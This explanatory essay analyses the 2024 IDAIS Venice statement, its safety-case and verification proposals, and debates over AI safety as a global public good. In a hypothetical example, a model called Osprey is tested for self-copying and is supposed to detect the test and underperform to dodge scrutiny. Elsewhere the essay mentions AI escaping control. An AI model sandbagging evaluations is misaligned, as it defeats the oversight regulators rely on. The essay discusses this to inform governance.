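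Safety talks can even do harm if researchers, in explaining why a system is dangerous, reveal how to build a more capable one. IAPS's *Topics for Track IIs* also considers this risk. Guest and colleagues add that warnings can backfire, because they have repeatedly seen talk of AI's dangers make people keener to develop it. They advise organisers to keep technical details of new systems and military uses off the agenda.

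Officials can also welcome distinguished foreign guests and praise their statement without intending to act on it, which visitors may mistake for a policy commitment. The Financial Times, as quoted in Slashdot's *Chinese and Western Scientists Identify 'Red Lines' on AI Risks*, took the presence of officials in Beijing as a sign of "tacit official endorsement". The Chinese participants' statements elsewhere are better evidence of what they believe. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who signed at both meetings, told the UN Security Council that AI poses a risk of human extinction, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026).

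Other signatories spoke to Chinese audiences within weeks of the Beijing meeting. Xue Lan of Tsinghua told a state-run magazine that countries had "obvious common interests" in preventing loss of control. Zhang Hongjiang, the founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, warned that AI could lead to human extinction, but he proposed spending at least 10 or 15 percent of AI research and development on safety, rather than the one-third he had endorsed as a signatory. He seems to have been sincere about the danger but less committed to that spending target.

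The government showed no comparable change. Wu Zhaohui, the vice-minister of science and technology who had represented China at Bletchley, spoke about AI governance at a forum with foreign experts on 24 March, two weeks after the meeting. He mentioned that AI might threaten humanity's common interests, but AI Safety in China found no new official position in his speech.

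## The Venice statement of September 2024

IDAIS participants met for the third time in September 2024, at the Casa dei Tre Oci, the Berggruen Institute's building in Venice. The Beijing statement had listed things that no AI system should do. According to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, the next task was to work out how to enforce that list. On the first day, the participants discussed early-warning thresholds, safety institutes, verification and international governance. Their published statement mostly concerns agencies, tests and research budgets, and mentions a global public good in one line near the top.

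### From a global risk to a public good

The IDAIS statement begins with the claim that experts agree AI is likely to match or surpass human intelligence in the coming decades, and that many expect this "imminently". The signers cited no survey. The claim is defensible if "decades" can mean seven or eight decades, since even the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study expected AI to reach roughly that level by 2100. The signers added that malicious use or loss of control could be catastrophic for all of humanity, and that nobody yet has the science to prevent it.

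From this the signatories concluded that the "global nature of these risks" makes it necessary to recognise AI safety as a global public good. They left out several steps of the argument, which might go like this. A model that escapes control in one country could do damage in all the others, so anyone who prevents the escape protects every country at once, whether or not it paid. The protection is therefore non-rival and non-excludable. This gives countries an incentive to free ride, so governments have to agree on how to share the cost.

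The missing steps matter because preventing a danger that exists everywhere is not always a public good. People die in car accidents in every country, but a seat belt protects only the person wearing it. The signers' argument applies only to catastrophes that spread across borders, so it does not cover a biased hiring program used in one city. Economists can also question whether the argument holds for such catastrophes.

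The signers then asked states to treat AI safety as "a cooperative area of academic and technical activity", separate from their competition over AI capabilities. This request is modest, because it would leave export controls and military programmes unchanged. Researchers could work together on projects such as a test of whether a model can copy itself, while each country kept its training methods secret. But somebody would have to decide which work counts as safety, and the signers did not say who. A method that makes a model follow orders reliably, for example, is safety research, but an army would also want it.

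The signers praised the summits at Bletchley and Seoul and the new safety institutes, but wanted states to go further. Each state should first set up an authority that can detect and respond to AI incidents, and these authorities should write a joint plan for severe ones. In the longer term, the signers wanted an international regime to "prevent the development of models that could pose global catastrophic risks". This would require the power to stop development, but in the three detailed proposals that follow, only national governments could have that power, not an international body. They could delay the training of a highly capable model until independent experts approve the developer's case that it is safe.

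### Emergency plans, safety cases and research funds

The first proposal is a set of agreements among national AI safety authorities. Developers would register their models so that officials know who is building what. They would also report incidents so that regulators elsewhere can look for the same fault. Contingency plans would set out who does what in an emergency.

The signers also wanted "tripwires" but did not define them. The official Chinese translation uses 预警触发点, "early-warning trigger point". It appears in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024), a news item from Tsinghua AIR, the institute that Ya-Qin Zhang heads. The Chinese term suggests a test result or event that sets off a response the parties have already agreed on. The advantage is that they can agree on it before any particular company has money at stake.

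An international body would bring the national authorities together and make sure that every state adopts at least registration, disclosure and tripwires. Later it could set standards for verification, which states would enforce on one another, for instance by closing their markets to countries that don't comply. The Chinese version uses "supervise" (监督) instead of "enforce". The signers did not say which countries would belong to the body, whether it would be part of the United Nations, or what it could do about a member that ignored it.

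Some people close to IDAIS doubted that international agreement was the right first step. Concordia AI (2024) reported that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment argued for "safety in parallel" rather than "safety by agreement" at a forum in Shanghai two months earlier. At least eight of the later Venice signatories also spoke there. Sheehan thought national leaders would find it hard to agree soon, so American and Chinese experts should first compare good practice. Much of the Venice scheme could begin in parallel, because a country can register models and demand audits without waiting for others.

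The second proposal, the safety assurance framework, would require developers to show their own government that their systems will not cross red lines such as those from Beijing. To limit the burden on developers of harmless systems, the signers proposed early-warning thresholds, which are levels of capability at which a model may be close to crossing a red line. Models below these thresholds would need only limited testing. Developers of models above them would have to submit a safety case, which the signers described as "a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community".

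They wanted this because testing alone gives only a rough picture of a model. If a model completes 3,000 test tasks without misbehaving, its true failure rate could still be as high as one in 1,000, at 95 percent confidence. If customers then gave it a million tasks a day, it could fail 1,000 times a day. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure, and even those would prove little if the model behaved differently outside the tests. A safety case therefore also needs arguments based on the system's design.

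But the signers had already written that the science needed to control advanced AI does not exist. If they are right, nobody can yet write an honest safety case for a sufficiently advanced model, and a strict regulator would have to reject every one submitted. The signers did not draw that conclusion. A lenient regulator could accept something weaker, and the Chinese text leaves room for this. Its translators render "safety case" first as an argument, then literally, and later as 安全报告, a "safety report", which need not contain an argument.

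Developers would also have to monitor models after release, because the signers expected AI systems to interact with users and with one another in ways that are hard to predict. They suggested automatic checks that the assumptions behind the safety case still hold, a central database of incidents, and reports on where critical systems rely on AI. States would require regular pre-release testing and audits by outsiders with access to the developer's staff, systems and records. The signers also suggested that engineers have a personal duty to protect the public, as doctors and lawyers do. They did not propose licensing AI engineers, who therefore could not lose a licence for breaking that duty as doctors can.

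The third proposal is a series of Global AI Safety and Verification Funds, which would pay for basic safety research and for work on verification methods, which let one party check another's claims about its AI systems. A government could start by checking a developer's test results and whether the promised safeguards are in place. Later, states might check each other's compliance and their declarations of large training runs. As possible methods, the signers listed independent audits, software that records events, and functions built into AI chips.

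In their summary, the signers wanted governments and philanthropists to pay for the research, but in the detailed section they also included corporations among those who should make the funds possible. Research that depends on the companies it examines is not very independent. The funds would also suffer from free riding, because a country can use published safety research without paying for it, and the signers did not suggest how to divide the cost.

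### One model, from registration to shutdown

Suppose a company called Northlight wants to train a model called Osprey in a country that has adopted the whole scheme. The signers gave no figures, so the ones in this example are invented.

Northlight registers Osprey with the national authority and reports where it will train the model and with how much computing power. During training, its engineers regularly put Osprey in an isolated network and ask it to copy itself to another machine, giving it hints. The authority has set the early-warning threshold at 5 successes in 100 attempts. Osprey succeeds in 1 of 100 attempts in January, 2 in February and 12 in March. The March result exceeds the threshold, but Osprey has not crossed the Beijing red line on replication, because it still needs human help.

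This crosses a safety threshold, so the authority informs its counterparts through the international body, and two other countries order the same test for models of similar size. At home, the authority has chosen the strictest option the signers proposed, so Northlight may not continue training until independent experts approve a safety case.

Northlight's engineers argue that Osprey could not get out even if it tried. The model's files take up 2,000 gigabytes and the data centre's only outgoing line carries 5 gigabytes a day, so sending out a full copy would take 400 days. An alarm would sound within an hour. The safety case also covers the company's organisation. The head of security can stop a release, and nobody's bonus depends on the launch date. The auditors interview staff, inspect the building and find a maintenance line with no limit. Northlight disconnects it, and the experts approve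 the case.

Northlight then sells Osprey for office work. Some months later, a customer connects it to the controls of a power station, which the safety case does not cover. An automatic check detects the unfamiliar setting and shuts the model down, ideally without also shutting down the power station. Northlight reports the incident, and the authority puts it in a database that foreign regulators can read.

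A foreign government may still doubt that Northlight ran its tests honestly. Northlight will not hand over Osprey's files, because a competitor could copy them. The signers hoped research would produce ways to verify the tests without handing over the files. For example, inspectors from both countries could run the tests inside a sealed computer that reveals only the score and a fingerprint of the model, a short code that changes if anyone alters the files. They could then check that the model on sale has the same fingerprint.

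The scheme is most likely to fail near the start. If Osprey detects the copying test and underperforms, it scores 1 in 100, stays below the threshold and gets only the limited testing meant for harmless models. Northlight could also keep Osprey for its own use, since the signers' summary requires a safety case only before deployment, though elsewhere they extended the burden of proof to systems that developers merely "develop". If Northlight moves to a country outside the scheme, only the threat of losing foreign customers would still put pressure on it.

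### Demands that an outsider could check

An outsider could check whether several of the demands have been met. At the national level, these are an authority that deals with AI incidents, a register of models and a legal requirement for independent audits. At the international level, they are the continuation of the summits and the creation of the international body.

Other demands are too vague to check. States must fund their safety institutes "sufficiently", and the research funds should grow to "a significant fraction" of the world's spending on AI research and development. Concordia AI reported that at the Shanghai forum, Ya-Qin Zhang proposed devoting 10 percent of AI research and development to safety, while Ji Weidong of Shanghai Jiao Tong University supported a third. Zhang had signed the Ditchley statement, which asked leading developers for a third of their budgets. "A significant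 fraction" could describe either figure, which may be why the signers chose it.

The early-warning thresholds have no numbers, and the signers set no deadlines and named no state or company. They wrote that developers "must" demonstrate that their systems will not cross red lines, but only that states "could" require expert approval before further training, the measure that would burden developers most. All three proposals follow an invitation to "consider setting up" such processes, so a government that considered them and declined would technically have done what the signers asked.

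A government could also claim to have carried out nearly all of the statement's recommendations while doing very little. It could open a safety office with five employees, start a register with no penalty for leaving models out, send two delegates to an annual meeting and give $1 million to a research fund.

The signers had reasons to be vague. A numerical threshold from 2024 would probably be out of date by now, and they admitted that scientists still had to agree on the risks and the red lines. Officials would have had to negotiate the numbers anyway. But the Venice statement, unlike the pause letter, set no deadline, so its failure could never be tied to a particular date.

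### The signatories

The organisers' page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, marks 33 people as Venice signatories. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists only 31, omitting Ya-Qin Zhang and Dawn Song. Zhang convened the meeting and publicly praised its results, so the shorter list is almost certainly wrong to omit him. Both lists could be missing other names. The organisers' release mentions "former heads of state" among the guests, but Mary Robinson is the only one on either list, so another may have attended without signing.

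The table sorts the 33 by where they worked, with the organisers and hosts in a row of their own.

| Place of work | Number | Signatories |
|---|---|---|
| China | 12 | Fu Ying, He Tianxing, Lu Chaochao, Tang Jie, Wang Zhongyuan, Xue Lan, Yang Chao, Yang Yaodong, Andrew Yao, Yi Zeng, Zhang Hongjiang, Ya-Qin Zhang |
| United States | 5 | Sam Bowman, Tino Cuéllar, Gillian Hadfield, Stuart Russell, Dawn Song |
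| Europe | 4 | Chen Xin, Sebastian Hallensleben, Mary Robinson, Robert Trager |
| Canada | 3 | Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Benjamin Prud'homme |
| Singapore | 2 | Kwok-Yan Lam, Ong Chen Hui |
| Organisers and hosts | 6 | Isabella Duan, Adam Gleave, Fynn Heide, Conor McGurk, Dawn Nakagawa, Saad Siddiqui |
| No post given | 1 | Dan Baer |

Of the 27 signatories who were not organisers or hosts, 12 worked in China, so the two sides were fairly well balanced. But no signatory worked in Africa, Latin America, India, Japan or Korea, which is a narrow base for a claim about the whole world. Many signatories were also colleagues, so the 33 signatures represent fewer than 33 independent opinions. Six of the twelve in China had posts at Tsinghua University. Yao was dean of both institutes where He Tianxing worked, and Prud'homme worked at Mila, the institute that Bengio founded.

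The organisers describe the signatories as scientists, but only about 18 worked in AI or computer science. Four specialised in law, public policy or international relations. No signatory is listed with a post in economics, although the statement's best-known phrase, "global public good", comes from that field.

Several signatories had held high office. Robinson had also been the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, Fu Ying a Chinese vice-minister of foreign affairs, and Cuéllar a judge on the California Supreme Court. The two signatories from Singapore came closest to speaking for a government, because they still held public posts. Ong was an assistant chief executive of the agency that regulates media and digital technology there, and Lam directed the country's AI Safety Institute.

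Few signatories came from the companies that would have to write safety cases. Bowman worked at Anthropic and was the only signatory from a leading American developer. Tang was chief scientist of the Chinese company Zhipu AI, whose chief executive had signed in Beijing. Both were also professors. Four more signatories belonged to the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence or the Shanghai AI Laboratory, state-backed institutes that build their own models. Nobody from OpenAI or Google DeepMind signed, and neither did the ByteDance and RealAI executives who had signed in Beijing.

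Tsinghua AIR reported that Fu, Xue and Zeng, some of the best-connected Chinese signatories, took part remotely. In the organisers' release, Ya-Qin Zhang said that many governments, "including China", had used IDAIS statements as a reference for policies and regulations. He named no regulation, and as a convenor he had an interest in believing that the statements influenced governments.

### Four meanings of "global public good"

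Three other texts used the phrase in 2024, not all in the same sense. In July, a group of Chinese scholars released a working report called *AI Safety as Global Public Goods* at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Blomquist and colleagues, who include two of its writers, Kai Jia and Jing Zhao, describe it as a report on AI governance in general, with safety alongside reliability and fairness. The report treats the ability to govern AI as a public good. Once one country has learned how to regulate a technology, others can copy the method, as they have in aviation and nuclear safety. The file with the English translation is named "AI Governance as Global Public Commons" instead. Economists would object to the change, because a commons, such as a fishery, is rival, unlike a public good.

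On 22 September, two weeks after Venice, 21 researchers and policy experts signed a declaration following a meeting at UN headquarters in New York, according to Informed Futures' *AI experts put forward the Manhattan Declaration*. The third of ten points in *The Manhattan Declaration on Inclusive Global Scientific Understanding of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is headed "Fostering AI as a global public good". The text under it is about AI that benefits humanity, improves health and education and respects human rights. It does not mention rivalry or exclusion, and the declaration does not use the phrase again.

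That same month the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*. Its members argued that pooling scientific knowledge globally allows "joint investment in a global public good", in a sentence that Blomquist and colleagues quote. They recommended a scientific panel, an exchange for AI standards, a network to train people in poorer countries and a global fund. According to the Chinese edition, *治理人工智能，助力造福人类* (United Nations, 2024), the members served in a personal capacity and did not have to endorse every point.

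| Text | Month in 2024 | What it treats as the public good |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai working report | July | The ability to govern AI |
| IDAIS, Venice statement | September | Safety from catastrophes caused by advanced AI |
| Manhattan Declaration | September | AI itself |
| UN advisory body's report | September | Shared scientific knowledge about AI |

Blomquist and colleagues classify the texts a little differently. They think the Manhattan signers treated scientific knowledge as the public good, which fits the declaration's general theme but not the heading where the phrase appears. They think the Venice signers meant safety protocols and verification methods, which benefit every user equally. The Venice signers did ask for such methods, but they applied the phrase to AI safety as a whole, and their stated reason was that the risks are global.

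Each text offers something different to a country like Senegal, which has no frontier AI developer. The Manhattan signers wanted it to have AI that improves its clinics and schools. The UN body would provide scientific knowledge and training, and the Shanghai scholars would provide methods of regulation to adapt. The Venice signers offered it protection from dangers that arise elsewhere, but only a small role in providing that protection. A Senegalese AI researcher, Seydina Moussa Ndiaye, signed in New York, but nobody from Africa signed in Venice.

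Bengio, Cuéllar, Prud'homme and Zeng signed in both places, and Zeng also sat on the UN body. They were consistent, because a person can want AI to be both safe and widely available. But a government that agrees to supply "a global public good" in AI could mean cheaper access to models, stricter control of them or more published research.

The Chinese wording adds another possible meaning. The Venice translation says outright that "we must" (我们必须) regard AI safety as a global public good. The Chinese title, "Venice Consensus of the International Dialogues on AI Safety", leaves out "global public good", though Tsinghua AIR put the phrase in its headline. Chinese writers on foreign policy also use the economists' term, 公共产品, for things that China gives the world. Huanqiu's *中国为全球人工智能治理贡献智慧* (2024), an article on a state-run news site about that summer's Shanghai conference, describes China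 as a responsible AI power that wants to provide the international community with more public goods. A Chinese official could therefore read the Venice sentence as a description of what China already does, while an economist would read it as a warning that every country will do too little.

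## Whether AI safety is a public good: the analysis since Venice

The shortfall in a global public good depends on what the good consists of and how countries' efforts combine. The Venice signers discussed neither, but Blomquist and colleagues took up both in March 2025. The sixteen co-authors include Robert Trager, who had signed in Venice, and Matt Sheehan, who wanted countries to work on safety in parallel before seeking an agreement. They don't all endorse every point, and they recommend further research rather than particular policies.

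### The good and its ingredients

Blomquist and colleagues separate the good from the means of producing it. For example, a stable climate is a public good, but a wind turbine that helps to stabilize it is a private one. The table applies the two tests, rivalry and exclusion, to five parts of AI safety.

| Part of AI safety | Rival? | Excludable? | Kind of good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absence of catastrophe | No | No | Public good |
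| Safety knowledge | No | Only for a time | Public good once published |
| Testing tools | Mostly not | Yes, if the owner keeps them secret | Public good or club good |
| Skilled staff | Yes | Yes | Private good |
| Computing power | Yes | Yes | Private good |

A company can patent a safety technique or keep it secret for a while. Blomquist and colleagues expect the idea to spread anyway, because AI researchers have usually published their work openly.

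Testing tools are harder to classify. Any number of laboratories can run the same software, but a developer who has seen a test can train a model to pass it, so a published test may become less useful to everyone. Governments may also keep good tools to themselves to stay ahead of rivals, even when sharing them would make AI safer for all.

Staff and computers are private goods. An engineer who spends Monday testing a model for Britain can't spend it testing one for Japan. A lighthouse also depends on private goods, such as bricks and the keeper's time, but its light is a public good. The fact that these inputs are for sale doesn't guarantee that anyone will buy enough of them.

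Developers have selfish reasons to invest in some safety. A model that gives wrong answers loses customers, so its maker will pay to correct it. But developers spend too little on preventing harm to people who are not their customers, and those people would be most of the victims of a catastrophe.

### Three ways in which efforts combine

Economists long assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of what everyone contributes. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Hirshleifer (1983) added two other cases, in which the amount equals the smallest contribution (weakest-link) or the largest (best-shot). Blomquist and colleagues find examples of all three cases in AI safety.

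Published research is a fairly good example of a sum, because each result adds to what is already known. Suppose five states can each spend 1 unit on research, and every unit returns 0.4 to each of the five. Each unit returns 2 in total, so the group gains, but the state that spends it gets back only 0.4.

| How many of the other four pay | Payoff from paying | Payoff from not paying |
|---|---|---|
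| None | −0.6 | 0 |
| Two | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Four | 1 | 1.6 |

A state is 0.6 better off if it does not pay, whatever the others do. If each follows its own interest, nobody pays and each gets 0, although each would get 1 if all five paid. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Hirshleifer's example of a weakest link was a dike around a circular island. The sea comes in at the lowest point, so nobody gains by building their section higher than the lowest one. Blomquist and colleagues see the same problem in AI, because unsafe development anywhere could endanger everyone. Suppose each of the five states has a developer to supervise, supervision takes 1 unit of effort, and each state's payoff is twice the lowest effort minus its own. If all five supervise, each gets 2 − 1 = 1, and a state that stopped would get 0. If nobody supervises, each gets 0, and a state that started alone would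 get −1. Both outcomes are stable, so states can get stuck in the worse one even though none of them wants to free ride.

Which outcome the states reach depends on what they expect of one another. If a state thinks each of the other four will supervise with probability p, independently of the rest, supervising is worth on average 2p⁴ − 1 to it. That is positive only if p is above about 84 percent. With nine other states, p would have to be above about 93 percent, so the good outcome is harder to reach in a larger group.

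In the experiments reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer found the least free riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under the best-shot rule, as theory predicts. Hirshleifer thought this might explain why people are so unselfish in disasters, when survival can depend on each person doing their duty.

Carlsson, Ek and Lange (2024), in *One bad apple spoils the barrel?*, tested groups whose effort had to reach an unknown threshold. The uncertainty reduced cooperation more under the weakest-link rule than under the sum rule, because under the weakest-link rule other members cannot make up for one low contribution.

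AI safety has this kind of uncertainty. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) describes a FAR.AI event that October at which a working group had to list the conditions for letting AI systems design their own successors. The suggestions included fixing computer security weaknesses, understanding in depth how to align more advanced systems, and making sure the resulting AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes.

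Few real problems follow the weakest-link rule strictly. Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, think a "weaker-link" rule is more common, where every contribution helps but the smallest makes the most difference. Preventing loss of control of a model probably follows this rule, because each developer's precautions help more when the others take them too. Suppose five developers each have a 10 percent chance of losing control, and precautions cut a developer's chance to 1 percent. With no precautions, the chance that all five keep control is 59 percent. The first developer to take them raises it to 65 percent, a gain of 6 points. If four have already taken them, the fifth raises it from 86 to 95 percent, a gain of 9 points.

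A best shot is a discovery that one country makes and everyone can use, such as a way of proving that a model will stay within set limits. Suppose the discovery costs 10 and would be worth 15 to one country and 4 to each of four others. The first country pays for it and still gains 5 overall, while the others get it free. The American economist Mancur Olson called a group "privileged" if one member gains enough to pay for the good alone. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that the great powers might supply some AI safety in this way, for their own protection.

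But if the largest gain is 8 instead of 15, nobody pays, although the five would gain 24 between them. And if two states would each gain 15, each prefers to let the other pay, so both may wait. This is why Hirshleifer found that the best-shot rule worsens the shortage of a public good. A discovery protects people only where developers use it, so once one laboratory has found a method, getting every developer to adopt it is a weakest-link problem.

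### What a statement can change

Suppose all five states in the research example sign a declaration that safety research is a global public good. The declaration does not change the payoffs, so each state still does 0.6 better by not paying. Changing the states' behaviour requires changing the payoffs. A penalty of 0.7 for not paying would make paying the better choice. The Beijing signers proposed a penalty of this kind, the loss of market access. The states could also make a binding agreement under which none pays unless all do. Each would then get 1 if all paid and 0 otherwise, but the states would need a way to check that the others had paid.

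A joint statement can do more in the weakest-link example. If each state thinks the others are 70 percent likely to supervise their developers, supervising is worth about −0.5 to it, so no state supervises. If a statement raises that expectation to 90 percent, supervising is worth about 0.3 and becomes sensible for all of them. The statement requires no sacrifice from anyone and changes no payoff. It works like the published list that let Anna and her colleagues speak up.

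IDAIS statements are only weak evidence of what governments will do, because a Chinese professor who signs one can't promise that Beijing will inspect its laboratories. Verification would be much stronger evidence.

An institution can also help states decide who should contribute. In one of Arce and Sandler's examples, two states each get 2 if both contribute. If only one does, it gets 1 and the free rider gets 3, and if neither does, both get 0. Without coordination, each may contribute at random half the time, so that nobody contributes in a quarter of cases and each gets 1.5 on average. If a body they both trust tosses a coin to choose which one contributes, each gets 2 on average. Neither gains by disobeying, since the chosen state would get 0 instead of 1, and the other 2 instead of 3.

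Arce and Sandler cite the economist Scott Barrett's finding that the treaties most likely to win agreement are those that achieve little. In the 1985 Helsinki Protocol, European countries promised to cut sulphur emissions by 30 percent from their 1980 levels. On average, they had made two-thirds of that cut before drafting the treaty. An AI treaty could likewise require tests that developers already run.

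### A gain from racing ahead

In these examples, a state that makes no effort only saves money, but a state that neglects AI safety may also get ahead of its rivals. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) therefore distinguishes free riding on others' safety spending from racing, where competition itself pushes developers to cut precautions.

In the weakest-link game with two rival powers, each gets 1 if both hold back for the sake of safety. If both race, neither gets ahead and each gets 0. If only one holds back, it gets −1 and the racer gets g, the value of the lead. A power that thinks its rival will hold back with probability p should also hold back if p is greater than 1/(2 − g).

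| Value of racing alone (g) | Confidence in the rival needed to hold back |
|---|---|
| 0 | More than 50% |
| 0.5 | More than 67% |
| 0.9 | More than 91% |
| Above 1 | No confidence is enough |

When g is below 1, the game is a stag hunt, named after two hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. Each player prefers to cooperate if the other does, so reassurance helps, though the players need more of it as g rises. When g is above 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each player would race even if it were certain that the other would hold back, so a statement of good intentions would achieve nothing and might even tempt a rival to race.

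Blomquist and colleagues describe the rivalry between states as a prisoner's dilemma because states fear their competitors will spend on capabilities instead of safety. But a state that would invest in safety if it trusted its rivals is in a stag hunt. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), which compares AI governance with climate change and other failures of cooperation, leaves open whether AI is an assurance problem, meaning one that trust would solve.

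The answer depends partly on how dangerous racing is. Suppose a lead is worth 3 before counting any risk, and a disaster would subtract 20. If racing alone brings a 5 percent chance of disaster, racing is worth 3 − 1 = 2 on average, more than the 1 from holding back together. At 15 percent, racing is worth 0, so a power that trusts its rival to hold back will do the same. Scientists could therefore turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt by convincing both powers that the risk is above 10 percent. This would require much more agreement about the size of the risk than surveys of AI researchers have found.

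*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) gives a fuller model, in which two companies choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed speed. Disaster becomes possible only when the leading company's AI goes beyond what safety research can handle. It can then happen at any time, and would permanently end both companies' profits. When the risk is low, racing is the only stable outcome. When it is high, racing is no longer stable, and the companies can keep to a safe pace out of self-interest. In between, both outcomes are stable, so a statement that changes what the companies expect of each other could matter.

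Their equations also show how much risk a company might accept. Suppose that joint racing raises both companies' profits by 20 percent a year, and that safety research advances at half the racing speed. Keeping pace with safety research then raises profits by 10 percent a year. If racing carries a constant risk of disaster, the companies do better by keeping to that slower pace only when the risk exceeds about 10 percent a year. Most people would want them to slow down at a much lower risk. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a disaster costs the companies only their profits, and companies that cared about other people's losses would slow down at a lower risk.

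Secrecy makes restraint harder. A company that can hide a new model can build a longer lead before its rival responds, so it gains more by cheating. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that companies need to know about the models their rivals use internally as well as the ones those rivals sell. They think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

Conitzer adds that the case against starting a second project depends on whether its risk adds to the first's. Suppose one country has started a project with a 20 percent chance of causing a global disaster. If a second country's project has a separate 20 percent chance, the total rises to 36 percent, which is a strong reason not to start the second project. But if both use the same method, and it is either safe for both or disastrous for both, the second project adds no danger. The second country may as well join the race, because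 it would only fall behind by staying out.

### Objections to the label

Some safety research also makes AI more capable, which Blomquist and colleagues call the "safety-capability paradox". For instance, interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, can help an inspector find a hidden fault and help an engineer build a stronger system. A government that shares such work may help a rival build more capable AI, so it has a reason to keep the work secret even though secrecy leaves everyone less safe.

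Blomquist and colleagues reply that the difficulty affects some of the tools without changing the nature of the good. Every country still benefits if nobody loses control of an AI system. They also list work that states can separate fairly easily from capabilities, including shutdown mechanisms, incident-handling procedures, and tools that detect harmful content. For more sensitive work, trusted intermediaries could share the main results without the technical details. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an agenda written by an international group of scientists, similarly names verification, risk-management standards, and risk evaluations as areas where competitors gain by cooperating. This answer is good for tests and emergency plans but weaker for research on making models reliably do what people want, because that research, which may be the most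 important for safety, also makes products better.

Calling AI safety a global public good may also spread responsibility too thinly. There is a simple moral case that the few companies and states building frontier AI should make it safe, but treating safety as everyone's job can give them an excuse to wait for others. Companies may also invest less in safety if they expect to pay for discoveries and then have to share them.

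The weakest-link example suggests that this need not happen. In that example, responsibility belongs to the states with a developer to supervise, and everyone else can do little to prevent an escape. Blomquist and colleagues also note that safety rules for nuclear power, aviation and food were domestic before they became international. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear plant, led first to domestic reforms. Blomquist and colleagues warn against spending years on a treaty for something that one company could do alone. The economists' term by itself describes only who benefits from a good, so a statement that uses it still has to specify who should pay.

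Poorer countries did little to create the danger, but they have reason to worry that uniform safety rules could delay their access to AI or make it more expensive. In climate talks, developing countries feared that limits on emissions would hold back their industries, and governments adopted the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities". Some critics object to the vocabulary of public goods itself, because it presents injustice as a market failure and reduces the state's role to repairing markets. A common reply to poorer countries' concerns is that safe AI will eventually make everyone richer. Blomquist and colleagues don't think this is enough, since countries with no say in the rules may miss the early benefits and be left out of later decisions.

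Where the weakest-link rule applies, rich countries have a selfish reason to help poorer ones. Suppose one of the five states in the earlier example cannot afford its share. Without help, supervision fails and everybody gets 0. If the other four each pay an extra 0.25 to cover the share, they still get 0.75 each. But a state can pretend to be poor. Barbieri and Malueg studied weakest-link games in which each participant's costs are known only to itself, and found that even the best stable outcome is inefficient (*Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*).

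"Safety-washing" means describing an advance in capabilities as an advance in safety. The public-good label makes it more tempting because public goods have a claim on public money. If governments set up the research funds proposed in Venice, a company could apply for a grant to make its models follow instructions better, work it would have done anyway to please customers. Blomquist and colleagues want measures and audits that can distinguish real safety improvements from relabelled capability improvements, but list this among the problems that still need research. In the meantime, a fund could give priority to work that no customer would pay for, such as tests of whether a model can copy itself.

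### AI itself as a public good

The *Global AI Governance Action Plan*, published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs in July 2025, described AI itself as "an international public good that benefits humanity". Bengio used almost the same phrase five months later, but the two lead to different rules about who should have access to a model.

A model sold only as an online service is excludable. If its developer publishes the weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model behaves), anyone can copy them, and the copies cannot be recalled. Published weights are also non-rival, but the chips needed to run them are rival. A country without data centres can download a large model but may be unable to use it.

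The Chinese plan favours publication. It calls for cross-border open-source communities, help for developing countries, and "the open flow of non-sensitive technology resources". A further plan from July 2026, summarised in China Daily's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026), adds better access to computing power. *China's AI models bring innovation, opportunities, not threats* (2026), a commentary from the state news agency Xinhua, argues that AI should be "a common asset of all humanity" and puts downloads of Chinese open models at more than 10 billion. China has a commercial interest in this argument because its companies make most of the best open models, but companies and public services in poorer countries benefit too.

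The word "non-sensitive" leaves Beijing free to decide what to share. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Xi Jinping's speech in Shanghai that July encouraged open source but also demanded "security and controllability". Webster thinks the government had not yet decided how to balance the two. Stan (2026), in *Xi pitches open-source AI to BRICS*, reports that Xi proposed an open-source AI community to the BRICS group of large emerging economies in September, but their joint declaration did not mention it.

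In October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that the controls would cover the deployment of restricted models abroad, but not access through websites and apps or anything already public. Exporters had to start registering certain transfers immediately. Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) said Beijing was not stopping the flow of models but was "making clear that it can". A good that a government can withhold in this way is excludable, at least until a developer publishes it.

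One of the ministry's reasons for the controls was to prevent misuse, including by systems that write malicious software on their own. If the controls work, they will make AI less of a public good and may make people everywhere safer. The European Union's AI Act makes a similar distinction. Stan explains that it exempts developers of genuinely open models from some of the paperwork, unless the model poses a "systemic risk".

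Bengio's version is closer to these restrictions than to the Action Plan's strong support for openness. He is concerned with three dangers: weak groups that use AI to cause destruction, strong groups that use it to gain too much power, and systems that escape control. The danger from weak groups is an argument against publishing the weights of a model that could help build a weapon. But limiting such models to a few groups increases the danger from strong groups. A consistent policy would therefore share decisions about the most capable models, and the benefits from them, without necessarily sharing the weights.

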